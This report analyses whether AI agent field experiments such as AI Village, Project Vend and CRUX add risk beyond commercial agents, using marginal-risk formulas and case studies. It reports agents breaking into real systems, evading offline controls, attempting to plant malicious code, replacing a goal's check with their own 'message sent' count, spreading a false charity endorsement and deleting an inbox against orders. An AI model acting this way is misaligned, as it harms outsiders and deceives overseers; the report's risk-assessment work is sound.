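# Do field experiments with AI agents add risk beyond commercial agent deployment?

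## What an agent field experiment is and what marginal risk means

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, browsing the web, sending messages or paying for things. A person or company gives it a goal. The model chooses a first step, the software around it carries out that step and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. This cycle can continue for minutes or weeks. An agent can do harm directly, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, while a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it.

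In an agent field experiment, researchers let an agent act among real people, services or markets to observe it. Such experiments multiplied in 2025 and 2026, and people disagree about whether they add to the risk from the agents that companies and private users already run. The disagreement comes partly from grouping field experiments with other kinds of testing, and partly from the phrase "adds almost nothing", which can refer to several different quantities.

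### Field experiments and what people confuse them with

In AI Village, a group of agents pursues open-ended goals together over months. In Project Vend, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude run a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRUX, a project that began by having an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review into the App Store.

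Kapoor and colleagues place work of this sort in a wider class, "open-world evaluations", which they tell apart from ordinary benchmarks along five dimensions:

1. Openness: does the agent work in a live setting with real users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside?
2. Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another?
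3. Number of tasks: do the researchers set one task or a handful, so that they can inspect each closely?
4. Human intervention: may people step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under study, such as a CAPTCHA?
5. Method of evaluation: do the researchers rely mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs, or on a single score across many runs?

No single dimension settles the classification. Anthropic's agents searched for security flaws in the Firefox browser, a real setting, but this was not an open-world evaluation because the aim was to ship fixes rather than to learn what agents can do. Claude's long attempt to play Pokémon does count as one, although it took place in a sandbox. Open-world evaluations and field experiments therefore overlap but are not the same. Openness matters most for third parties, the people and organisations affected by an agent they did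 not agree to use or study, because an agent confined to a video game has no outsiders to harm. The other dimensions affect risk less directly. A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, and human help can get it past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it.

A capability test has the narrower purpose of measuring what a model can do. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had agents try to break into a simulated computer network. It gave them access to the open internet so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that some agents took unsanctioned actions (ones outside the scope their operators intended) against real people and organisations. One tried to get malicious code into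 a public open-source project. None of them broke out of the sandbox, because the internet access was part of the design.

This test differs from a field experiment in where the operators wanted the agent to act. AISI intended its agent to act in a simulation and gave it internet access so it could get tools. Project Vend studied how an agent dealt with real customers. CRUX is a borderline case because it measured a capability, but on Apple's live platform.

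Other tests reached the internet by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes runs in which the company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The models broke into the systems of real organisations, which they mistook for part of the exercise during most of each run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident with the same cause, which the company found in August in transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider search after that found no other case as severe. The incident in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is harder to classify, because the models themselves got around the controls that should have kept them offline.

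No one decided to expose the public to an agent in any of these sealed tests. The tests are good evidence of how well laboratories contain their models, and of what a capable model may do when it reaches real systems while working on a hard task. They are weaker evidence about field experiments, partly because of differences in safeguards, meaning the filters, permission limits, approvals and monitoring around a model, as distinct from its training. OpenAI (2026) noted that the AISI test and a sealed test that accidentally reached the internet both ran with reduced safeguards that did not reflect ordinary deployment. A field experiment may also remove safeguards, but it does not have to. The CRUX agent, for example, ran on OpenClaw, a generally available agent program, with most of its default settings.

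Commercial deployment is the use of agents by companies or private users, either as products or with generally available tools. It also goes wrong, as in a case described in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for agents. A security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval.

In this report, a "research run" is any run that someone makes to study, test or train a model, such as a field experiment or a capability test. Most of the gravest incidents of 2026 happened in research runs that were not field experiments, so a tally of harm from research runs overstates the harm from field experiments.

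### Marginal risk as a difference between two worlds

Safety engineers define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. The marginal risk of an activity is the expected harm with the activity minus the expected harm without it.

Let B be the expected harm in the world without the experiment. This is the baseline, and it includes everything that commercial agents do. The experiment adds N × p × S, where N is the number of runs, p the probability that a run causes harm, and S the average severity of the harm when it happens. The experiment may also prevent or replace some harm that would otherwise have occurred; call that D. Expected harm in the world with the experiment is then B + N × p × S − D. Subtracting B gives:

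**marginal risk = N × p × S − D**

D is easiest to see when a new system takes over an old job. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system with the process it replaces, including the old process's errors. If an agent runs a shop that a person would otherwise have run, the mistakes that person would have made belong in D. Many field experiments replace nothing, so for them D has to come from indirect benefits, such as revealing a flaw that companies then fix in their products. These benefits are much harder to quantify than a displaced manager's mistakes.

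The result does not depend on B. The experiment would add the same amount of harm whether commercial agents caused a thousand times more harm than experiments or none at all. This holds only to the extent that commercial agents and experiments do not affect each other. For example, p may be lower for experimental agents on websites that have already added defenses against commercial ones. Runs can also affect each other. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used, so those runs were not independent.

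Suppose, as an invented example, that commercial agents make 10 million runs a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10,000 of damage. Their expected harm is $1 million a year. Suppose researchers make 200 runs that replace no other runs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same damage. The research adds $2,000 of expected harm, even though each run is 100 times as likely to cause damage as a commercial run.

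| | Commercial agents | Field experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per run | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $1,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of the total | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Each experimental run is a hundred times more dangerous than a commercial run, but the experiments add little harm in absolute terms. Commercial agents cause nearly all the harm despite their very low rate per run. This conclusion rests on counting runs, and differences in severity can overturn it. If the harm from an experiment were a compromised software library costing $100 million, the same 200 runs would carry an expected harm of $20 million, twenty times the commercial total.

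A small share of the total risk can also be a large addition. The forum post *marginal risk is bs*, which argues against reasoning in terms of marginal risk, gives the example of a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If 99 equally careless laboratories already existed, this one would account for only about 1% of the total risk, but it would still add an average of about one pandemic every eight years. This is a good objection to reporting marginal risk as a percentage, but not to the definition, which uses the absolute difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also calls for the absolute difference, noting that a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks means a great many deaths, while a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks means hardly any.

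Rates per run can also mislead because runs differ in length. A run in AI Village can last for weeks, while a commercial agent may finish a task in minutes. Comparing the two run by run would make the experiment look worse simply because each of its runs contains more activity, so a fair comparison uses hours, actions or tasks of similar length.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which they use. Asking whether field experiments add risk beyond commercial deployment assumes a post-AI baseline, because commercial agents are already deployed in the world it takes as given. The paper warns that with such a baseline, each addition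 can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

### The 2024 framework and how much of it carries over

The practice of comparing a new danger with existing ones predates the AI debate. The European transport principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In AI, the most developed version came out of the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines how much these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. It sets out six steps, which the table lists beside their nearest equivalents for agent experiments.

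| Step | For open-weight models | For agent field experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Name the misuse, the people behind it and their resources | Name the harmful action, the accounts and money within the agent's reach, and the third parties it could affect |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this misuse happens without open models? | How much of this harm do commercial agents already cause? |
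| 3. Existing defences | Which filters, laws and other protections already work against it? | The same, plus the safeguards that the researchers kept or removed |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What can offenders do now that they could not do before? | How many runs, how likely and how severe a harm, less what the experiment displaces? |
| 5. Ease of defending against new risks | Can defences adapt to models that nobody can recall? | Can the researchers limit, watch and stop the agent? |
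| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | State what the analysis assumes about models, offenders and defences | State also what it assumes about the agent's own behaviour |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against the steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In two cases they worked through themselves, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for faked intimate images of real people. The framework does not predetermine the answer, which is a reason to borrow from it.

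Steps 3, 5 and 6 carry over to agent experiments with little change. Step 5 becomes easier because researchers can shut an agent down, whereas a developer cannot take back published weights, though what the agent has already done to outsiders may be as hard to undo. Step 1 needs rewriting because the 2024 framework starts from a malicious person, and a field experiment usually has none. The researchers mean well and the harm comes from the agent's own choices, although an outsider may also trick the agent.

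The serious problem comes between steps 2 and 4. In the misuse case, existing risk often makes an additional source of the same help less important. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet, so an attacker who already has one source gains little from the other. With accidents, the fact that somebody else's agent has deleted their files does not make a new agent any less likely to delete yours. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, make this argument about AI companies that relax their precautions because a rival has done so. They write that accident risk probably grows with the number of people exposed, and that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, two such models could double it. If the two events are independent, the chance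 of at least one is 1.99%, which is almost exactly double.

The common argument that an open model adds little risk because its capabilities are already available therefore fails when applied to agents. Availability can be a strong reason to expect little extra misuse, but it is a poor reason to expect few extra accidents. Estimating those requires knowing N, p and S for the experiment itself.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework excludes AI takeover scenarios and dangers that nobody yet understands at all. They also acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh benefits against risks or to account for what is lost by not releasing a model. These are large gaps for field experiments, because their purpose is often to find unknown dangers and their main benefit is the knowledge gained.

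The three positions in the debate emphasize different terms in the formula. The first is that field experiments add almost no risk, because N is tiny and the agents do little that commercial agents are not already doing on a far larger scale. The second is that p and S are higher in experiments, because researchers give agents more autonomy and resources than products do. The third is that D matters most, because without experiments society would learn about the risks of agents only from uncontrolled use.

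## The case that experiments add little to the risk from commercial agents

The argument that field experiments add almost nothing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies and private users already run very many agents that act online.
2. Anyone can run the same models with the same tools that researchers use.
3. A field experiment adds a handful of agents to those already running.
4. Therefore the harm that the experiment adds is negligible.

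A stronger version of this argument includes the claim that researchers log and watch what their agents do and can stop them, while many private users do none of this.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction, though people who run experiments have made parts of it for other purposes. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in AI Village had the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and one of them emailed an unsolicited thank-you note to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike was furious. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) criticised the project for letting agents email strangers without human review. Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, replied that he expected the time wasted by the emails to be "pretty minimal". He was describing the absolute size of the harm, and in the reply as Willison quotes it, he did not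 compare it with harm from commercial agents. Gizmodo reported that Binksmith also defended the project by citing the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

*Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents fail in live settings, starts from the first premise, that agents are already widely deployed. It cites the 2.6 million that registered in the first weeks of Moltbook, a social platform for agents. But it concludes instead that researchers need to study these systems because so little evidence exists about how they fail.

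### How many agents already act online

Nobody has a complete count of agents. The available figures measure people, installations, web requests or text processed, which don't convert neatly into a number of agents.

The most useful figures are counts of users. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Work and Codex, two of its agent products, had more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Codex alone had just over 5 million in June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Meta's personal agent Muse can run its own browser, fill in forms and buy things. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October 21. About a quarter of them use it each day,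 according to Rijo (2026) in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*. That is roughly 2.5 million people a day for one product in two countries. The number of agents could be higher, since OpenAI notes that Codex users increasingly run several tasks at once.

人民網's *AIエージェント495万超が稼働中 AIが自ら仕事をこなす時代に* (2026), an article on the website of China's *People's Daily*, puts the number of agents running in China at more than 4.95 million. It does not explain how anyone counted them, and some of its examples are narrow. One is a system that checks camera images of plastic film for defects, which has little in common with an agent that has an email account and a vague goal.

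Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project much larger numbers. They estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, counting each continuously running session as one agent. This is an estimate of what the hardware could support, and they say that demand may not keep up.

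OpenClaw, the agent program that CRUX used, shows how quickly private use can grow. It is free to install and connects a model to tools such as email, calendars and food delivery. The internet-scanning company Censys reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of installations it could see rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week at the end of January 2026. In February, the security firm SecurityScorecard counted more than 135,000, according to Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026).

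Both scans count only installations that outsiders can reach over the public internet, so they miss any that run privately on a laptop. Censys found that most of the reachable installations still required an access token. Censys and Constantinescu disagree about OpenClaw's default setting. Censys says it accepts connections only from the user's own machine, while Constantinescu says it accepts them from anywhere. If Censys is right, the exposed installations belong to users who changed the default, and the total number of installations is probably much larger. If Constantinescu is right, the scans may have counted a good part of the total. Neither scan measured how many installations were active on a given day.

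Web traffic is the least direct measure. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare found bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. Most bots are not agents; they include programs that copy pages to train AI models and others that scrape prices. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, the chief executive of the security firm HUMAN said that about half of the traffic on the websites it protects was non-human, while only about 2% came from agents.

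Even agent traffic is a poor measure of how many agents there are. According to Information Age, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, has said that a person shopping for something might visit a handful of websites, while an agent might visit 5,000. One such agent would make as many requests as about a thousand shoppers. Traffic data can also lead to an undercount, because agents that imitate human browsing can get past the systems that count bots.

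Traffic figures are better evidence of growth and of what agents do. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026) cites HUMAN's figure of 7,851% growth in agent traffic during 2025, nearly an eightyfold increase. According to Rijo, agent traffic in October 2026 was 2.6 times its September level and about eight times its August level. Most of this activity was fairly low-stakes, with 85% of requests going to product and search pages and 1.9% reaching a checkout. Agent use also grew on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that accounts classed as agentic generated 76% of the text the service processed, up from 8% a year earlier.

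The first premise is therefore true on any reasonable reading. Millions of people use agents on an ordinary day, and the number is rising fast. The traffic data also suggest that much of this use consists of looking things up. A low rate of harm among agents that mostly read product pages would be weak evidence about the risk from an agent that mostly writes to strangers.

### Why it matters that anyone can run the same agents

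The second premise also has good support. When AI Village sent its Christmas emails, it was using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released weeks earlier. Its agents had a computer, a group chat and Google Workspace accounts, and they sent email by clicking through the normal Gmail page.

Since then companies have begun selling nearly the same arrangement. OpenAI announced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes these agents, called "dots", as persistent agents that remember context and keep working over time, and likens them to OpenClaw and Muse. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, OpenAI opened them to some of its paying subscribers and published the source code of the framework they run on. Giving a model a computer and leaving it to work for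 days took some engineering in 2025, but by late 2026 some customers could do it with a paid subscription.

Agents outside experiments cause the same kind of nuisance. The blog AI Weirdness describes six unsolicited emails that its writer received within a minute from someone's agent.

None of this makes an accident in an experiment less likely, but the second premise still helps researchers estimate the chance of a rare harm, which a small experiment is too short to reveal. If experimental agents are the same as commercial ones, researchers can use the harm rate observed across the huge volume of commercial use.

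For example, suppose that commercial agents have worked for a total of a million days without causing a particular disaster. A standard rule in statistics is that if an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. If each day of work counts as a trial, that limit is 3 in a million per day. An experiment with ten similar agents over 30 days would then have less than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of causing the disaster.

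This is the best use of the large numbers in the first premise, but it has two weaknesses. It requires someone to notice the disasters and trace them to agents, which is doubtful for private users who keep no records. It also requires the experimental agents to resemble the commercial ones in their tasks and access, as well as in the model they run. A researcher who tests an unreleased model, switches off its safeguards or gives it an unusual amount of money cannot assume that the commercial rate of disasters applies.

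### What a handful of agents can add

An invented example shows how much depends on that resemblance. Suppose commercial agents work for a million agent-days (an agent-day is one agent working for one day) and cause one harmful event per 100,000 agent-days. Researchers then run ten agents for 30 days, or 300 agent-days.

| | Agent-days | Harmful events per agent-day | Expected events | Share of the new total |
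|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agents | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | n/a |
| Experiment at the same rate | 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.03% |
| Experiment at 1,000 times the rate | 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 | 23% |

If the experiment's ten agents cause harm at the same rate as commercial agents, they add very little to the total. Researchers could repeat the experiment 300 times and still expect less than one harmful event. At about 33 times the commercial rate, the experiment would add 1% to the harm from commercial agents. At 1,000 times, it would cause almost a quarter of all the harm, and at about 3,300 times it would cause as much as the commercial agents do. More severe harm would increase the experiment's share in the same way as a higher rate.

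A million agent-days is small by the standards of late 2026. If each daily user of Muse counts as one agent-day, Muse alone reaches a million in under ten hours and produces about 75 million in a month. At one event per 100,000 agent-days, that would be 750 events, and the three from the riskier experiment would fall from 23% of the total to 0.4%. The experiment would still cause three events, with the same victims. Calling the addition negligible in absolute terms therefore requires defending the 0.003 figure, and so the assumption that rates and severity are similar. That assumption has to be checked against measured harm rates. Some may also object on moral grounds that the risks other people impose don't justify adding more.

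The phrase "a handful of agents" can also understate how much an experiment does. Willison recounts that four of AI Village's agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025. That is at least five emails per agent-day, over at most 56 agent-days. Most of the emails contained factual errors, but many of the intended recipients never received them because the agents had made up most of the addresses. The rate of harmful events was far above anything in the table if every unwanted email counts, but it may have been zero if only serious damage does. Binksmith's "pretty minimal" is easier to defend by the second standard, and any comparison with commercial agents has to use the same standard for both.

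### The stronger version, with supervision

With supervision, the argument could still hold even if experimental agents are more hazardous to begin with. Suppose people monitor the riskier experiment in the table and stop nine in ten harmful actions before they take effect. The expected number of events from the experiment then falls from 3 to 0.3, or about 3% of the new total.

AI Village gives this version some support. It publishes its agents' activity, so Willison, an outsider, could reconstruct almost minute by minute how the email to Pike came about. The agent found Pike's address through a little-known feature of the code-hosting site GitHub and sent the message about six minutes later. The email identified its sender as an AI system and named the project. After the complaints, the operators told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. When a private agent misbehaves, its owner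 may never be identified or publish a log of what it did.

But the same case shows that keeping a log does not stop an agent. The project had described its agents' 300 emails in a blog post on November 21, a month before the message to Pike. Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have changed the instructions when the agents first began emailing organisations. Six minutes was enough time for someone watching live to step in, but someone reading the logs the next morning would have been too late to stop the message. The remedy also relied largely on the agents following an instruction. Willison noted that they had free use of a computer, so they could have signed up for email elsewhere even without their Google accounts.

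The comparison also assumes that many private users do not supervise their agents, which is plausible but hard to document. The best evidence comes from the exposed OpenClaw installations. Constantinescu reports that thousands of them lacked available security fixes and that tens of thousands had links to previously breached systems or known malicious addresses. These figures show that many owners were careless about who could get in, but they don't measure how closely owners watched what their agents did. The comparison also applies mainly to people who run agents on their own machines. A company that hosts agents for millions of customers can also keep logs and shut agents down, and it may have more staff to do so than a small research group.

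## The case that experiments create risks commercial products do not

People who think field experiments carry a risk of their own point out that researchers run them to find out what an agent will do, while a company that sells an agent would rather know in advance. To learn something new, researchers loosen limits that a product would keep. They set a broader goal, let the agent work for longer, or let it take more actions without approval, and so they seek out the rare conditions in which agents surprise their operators. On the live internet, some of those surprises affect third parties.

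The argument holds even if the experiment uses an ordinary commercial model. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 of every 100 runs under unusual conditions and in 1 of every million under ordinary ones. If 1 commercial run in 10,000 meets the unusual conditions, commercial agents would cause harm in about 2 runs per million. An experiment that always creates those conditions would cause harm in 1 run per 100, which is 5,000 times the commercial rate with the same model and tools. Researchers who relied on a long commercial record with little harm would not have expected this.

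According to AI Village's June 2026 FAQ, its operators typically send a message at the start of each goal and one to four more during the week, and otherwise "strongly avoid intervening". When agents stray far from the goal, the operators often leave them alone to see "how far they do end up diverging and what happens next".

Other researchers loosen more than that. Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI had turned off its model's guardrails in the July capability test that ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI Village, by contrast, always keeps cybersecurity safeguards on, according to its team's post *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*. The argument is therefore stronger for some experiments than for others, depending on which limits the researchers loosen.

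### How each feature could raise the risk

A vague goal leaves the agent to decide what counts as success and when to stop. Kozobarich, who followed AI Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents without a clear endpoint made up their own signs of progress. Asked to think of uses for a tool that lets them call on people to do physical tasks, they took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules and environmental sensors. This habit doesn't hurt outsiders if an agent measures its progress in planning documents, but it does harm if the agent measures progress in messages to strangers.

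Models also tend to act when they could first find out more. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests with simulated tools, all 19 open-weight models typically acted at the first opportunity. A vague goal gives models more occasions to do this, because it leaves more to find out.

Long runs give an agent more chances to err and produce more history than it can keep in memory. An AI Village agent condenses its recent history into notes after about 40 actions, then continues from the notes alone. Kozobarich observes that conclusions survive this process but the doubts attached to them disappear. Compression can also remove instructions, as happened when an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta researcher. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue explained that her order to wait for approval had worked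 on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the program compressed its history and lost the order. Yue was a private user, so this failure also occurs outside experiments, but an agent that runs for weeks will compress its history many times.

Approvals matter because a person can catch a mistake before it affects an outsider. Kapoor and colleagues report that their agent made up a phone number, which nobody noticed until a later review. Checking only whether the agent finished its task would not have caught the error. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which an agent does what the user wanted but damages something else along the way. The user may see the finished task and assume that nothing went wrong.

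Accounts and money mainly affect how severe the harm is. AI Village's agents have Google and GitHub accounts and share a credential for publishing websites with databases. An agent with such access can make commitments on its operators' behalf or publish in their name. It may also use its access in ways far out of proportion to the problem. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its whole email client to protect a secret. An agent may also be able to reach more than the accounts researchers give it at the start. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, lists as a risk that an agent will combine or expand its permissions beyond their intended scope.

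Agents working together can spread one another's errors. In autumn 2025, AI Village's agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, declined. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew over the following emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus's notes contained both the refusal and the supposed endorsement.

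The last feature of experiments is that no customer wants a particular result. A customer complains when an agent produces something useless or embarrassing, which gives the seller a reason to fix it. In an open-ended experiment, hardly any result counts as wrong, and a bizarre one may be the most interesting. This is the weakest item on the list because customers protect their own interests, which may conflict with those of strangers. For example, a firm that pays for sales emails wants them sent even if the recipients don't.

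The absence of a customer may even make agents safer. The AI Village team points out that its agents, unlike those in OpenAI's research runs, do not earn rewards for success. It suspects this is why they did not turn to desperate strategies when given impossible goals such as reducing global poverty. The team also writes that none of them "stepped out of bounds" over this, but agents pursuing the poverty goal made the false claims about Heifer, so the statement is true only if "out of bounds" means something like breaking into computers.

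### From random acts of kindness to mass email

On December 22, 2025, Adam Binksmith of Sage, the non-profit that runs AI Village, gave ten agents the week's goal of doing as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the full message and includes an AI model's day-by-day summary.

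The agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in AI, Claude Opus 4.5 would thank the maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs. Thank-you emails were easy to repeat, and by the end of the first day Haiku had sent 24 and Opus had sent 11.

The goal required evidence that the recipients were pleased, which was hard to get because hardly anyone answered. Meanwhile, the agents had adopted their own checks, which showed only that an email had been sent. After each one, they looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and made sure that the count in the Sent folder had gone up by one.

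Willison found this substitution in the transcripts behind the project's replay page, which he downloaded and had a coding agent search for Rob Pike's name. That morning Opus wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, another designer of programming languages, at 10:14, to Guido van Rossum, who created Python, at 10:28, and to Pike at 10:43. It recorded the email to Pike as a completed act as soon as the number of messages in the Sent folder went from 58 to 59, and then began looking for a fourth recipient.

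Pike posted the email online with a furious reply. Much of his anger was about the AI industry, its spending and its effect on the planet, but he was also insulted that "your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". Dan Abramov, a well-known web developer, wrote back that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked the agent to raise the matter with the others. Van Rossum replied "Stop." Rich Hickey, the creator of the Clojure language, published *Thanks AI!*, a complaint about a similar email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. It does not name AI Village, though the model and the season match. AI Digest's summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business.

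Accounts of the number of emails differ, partly because readers have run two campaigns together.

| | Autumn outreach | Acts of kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Charities and games journalists | Mostly developers and educators |
| Emails | About 300 attempted | "Hundreds", or 157 counted acts |
| Reached a person | A few dozen | No figure |

The figure of 300 dates from the autumn. Willison quoted Tekofsky's post as saying that the agents "sent" about 300 emails, but the post now says that they "attempted to send" that many and that only a few dozen reached anyone. Tekofsky gives the same account in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

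The December total is less certain. AI Digest's summary puts it at "hundreds" of emails but carries a warning that it may contain errors. Its running count stood at 157 acts on Christmas Day, but it is unclear whether all of these were emails and whether they came from one agent or all ten. Opus's Sent folder held 59 messages after the email to Pike, though some may date from earlier goals. A total between 100 and 300 would fit these figures. A larger share of the emails probably arrived than in the autumn, since Opus had learned to take real addresses from public code records.

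Willison thought the project was an interesting test of what models do with abstract goals, but he objected that it wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He considered the agents' factual mistakes beside the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes. He thought a human should decide whether to contact a stranger. He also disliked the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", which had led some people to blame Anthropic.

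Binksmith replied that the agents had only recently begun to email many people, so the team had not yet worked out what to do about it. The agents had email accounts because the project studies tasks that require contact with the world, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but he acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" and said that others had also reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted.

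The new rule of December 26 barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. Some of them switched to preparing contributions to other people's software projects, and 37 minutes later Binksmith barred those too. The operators later added a stricter control, which requires agents to submit a request before contacting a person or posting on a site for humans. The operators approve a request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. According to the FAQ, they added this control because agents often overestimated or ignored that value.

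### How far the episode supports the argument

The harm was small. If 300 people had each lost two minutes to an email, the total would have been ten hours. On the forum Hacker News, one user, mgraczyk, described the email to Pike as "less bad than normal spam", and another, habryka, stressed that nobody had sent it for personal gain. Spammers send billions of messages a day, so the agents added a negligible amount to the world's unwanted email.

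The small size of the harm is the only part of this defence that bears on marginal risk. The volume of ordinary spam is part of the baseline, and the absence of a profit motive affects how much we blame the operators but not how much time recipients lost.

Defenders can also point out that a commercial user could have set the same goal, and private users do appear to set such goals. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an unsolicited email he received in 2026 from a self-described agent. Its operator had apparently given it a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. He conceded that a person might have been posing as an agent, though he thought the email read like a machine's work.

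This is a good reply to the claim that only experiments can produce such behaviour, but the emails still added harm. Without the experiment, no agent would have emailed Pike to thank him on Christmas Day, so the experiment displaced no harm and D was close to zero.

The December emails were one of several incidents, which is better evidence for the argument than the emails alone. AI Village set its agents 16 goals between April and December 2025. By Tekofsky's account, the operators stepped in or wrote new guidance during four of them because of how the agents dealt with outsiders: the poverty goal, a puzzle game, the acts of kindness and a study with human participants. In the study, the operators had to keep the agents from misleading participants about payment and about approval by an ethics board. Misleading them could have done more damage than sending a thank-you note. Four goals in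 16 is a high rate of trouble, even if most of it was mild.

It is still hard to say which feature was responsible. The goal was vague about what kindness meant but specified "as many" acts as possible. A marketing department might give a commercial agent the same kind of target. No comparison group had the same goal with a fixed number of acts, or with a person approving each message. Tekofsky herself calls the project's events "existence proofs", which show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it would elsewhere.

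Critics also object that the recipients had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The email to Pike ended with a notice that the project publishes all conversations by default, so anyone who wrote back to complain gave the project more material. Abramov's complaint now appears in AI Digest's account of the week, and AI Village offers its full transcripts to researchers. Spammers also waste people's time, but they do not usually study and publish the replies.

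The notice does count in the project's favour, since it told recipients they were dealing with an AI system, which few spammers would do. Some people also thought it absurd to demand consent for a thank-you note. In another Hacker News discussion, a user called davorak argued that no person had decided to thank Pike, so the message was simply spam. Knowing the size of the risk is not enough to answer the moral question of whether researchers need consent even when the likely harm is this slight.

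Experiments on unwitting readers predate AI agents. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) is sympathetic to Pike but notes that in the 1980s he helped design a program that posted computer-generated messages to an online dating forum, where many readers mistook it for a person. Those readers had at least chosen to open the forum, whereas the agent's message arrived in Pike's inbox.

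## The case that without experiments society learns only from uncontrolled use

On a third view, an experiment should be judged mainly against what would happen without it. Companies will keep selling agents and private users will keep running them, whether or not anyone studies the results. Calling off an experiment spares the few people it would have reached, but everyone else still has to deal with agents. Society also loses a full log of what the agent did, a possible comparison between set-ups, and a published account that outsiders can check.

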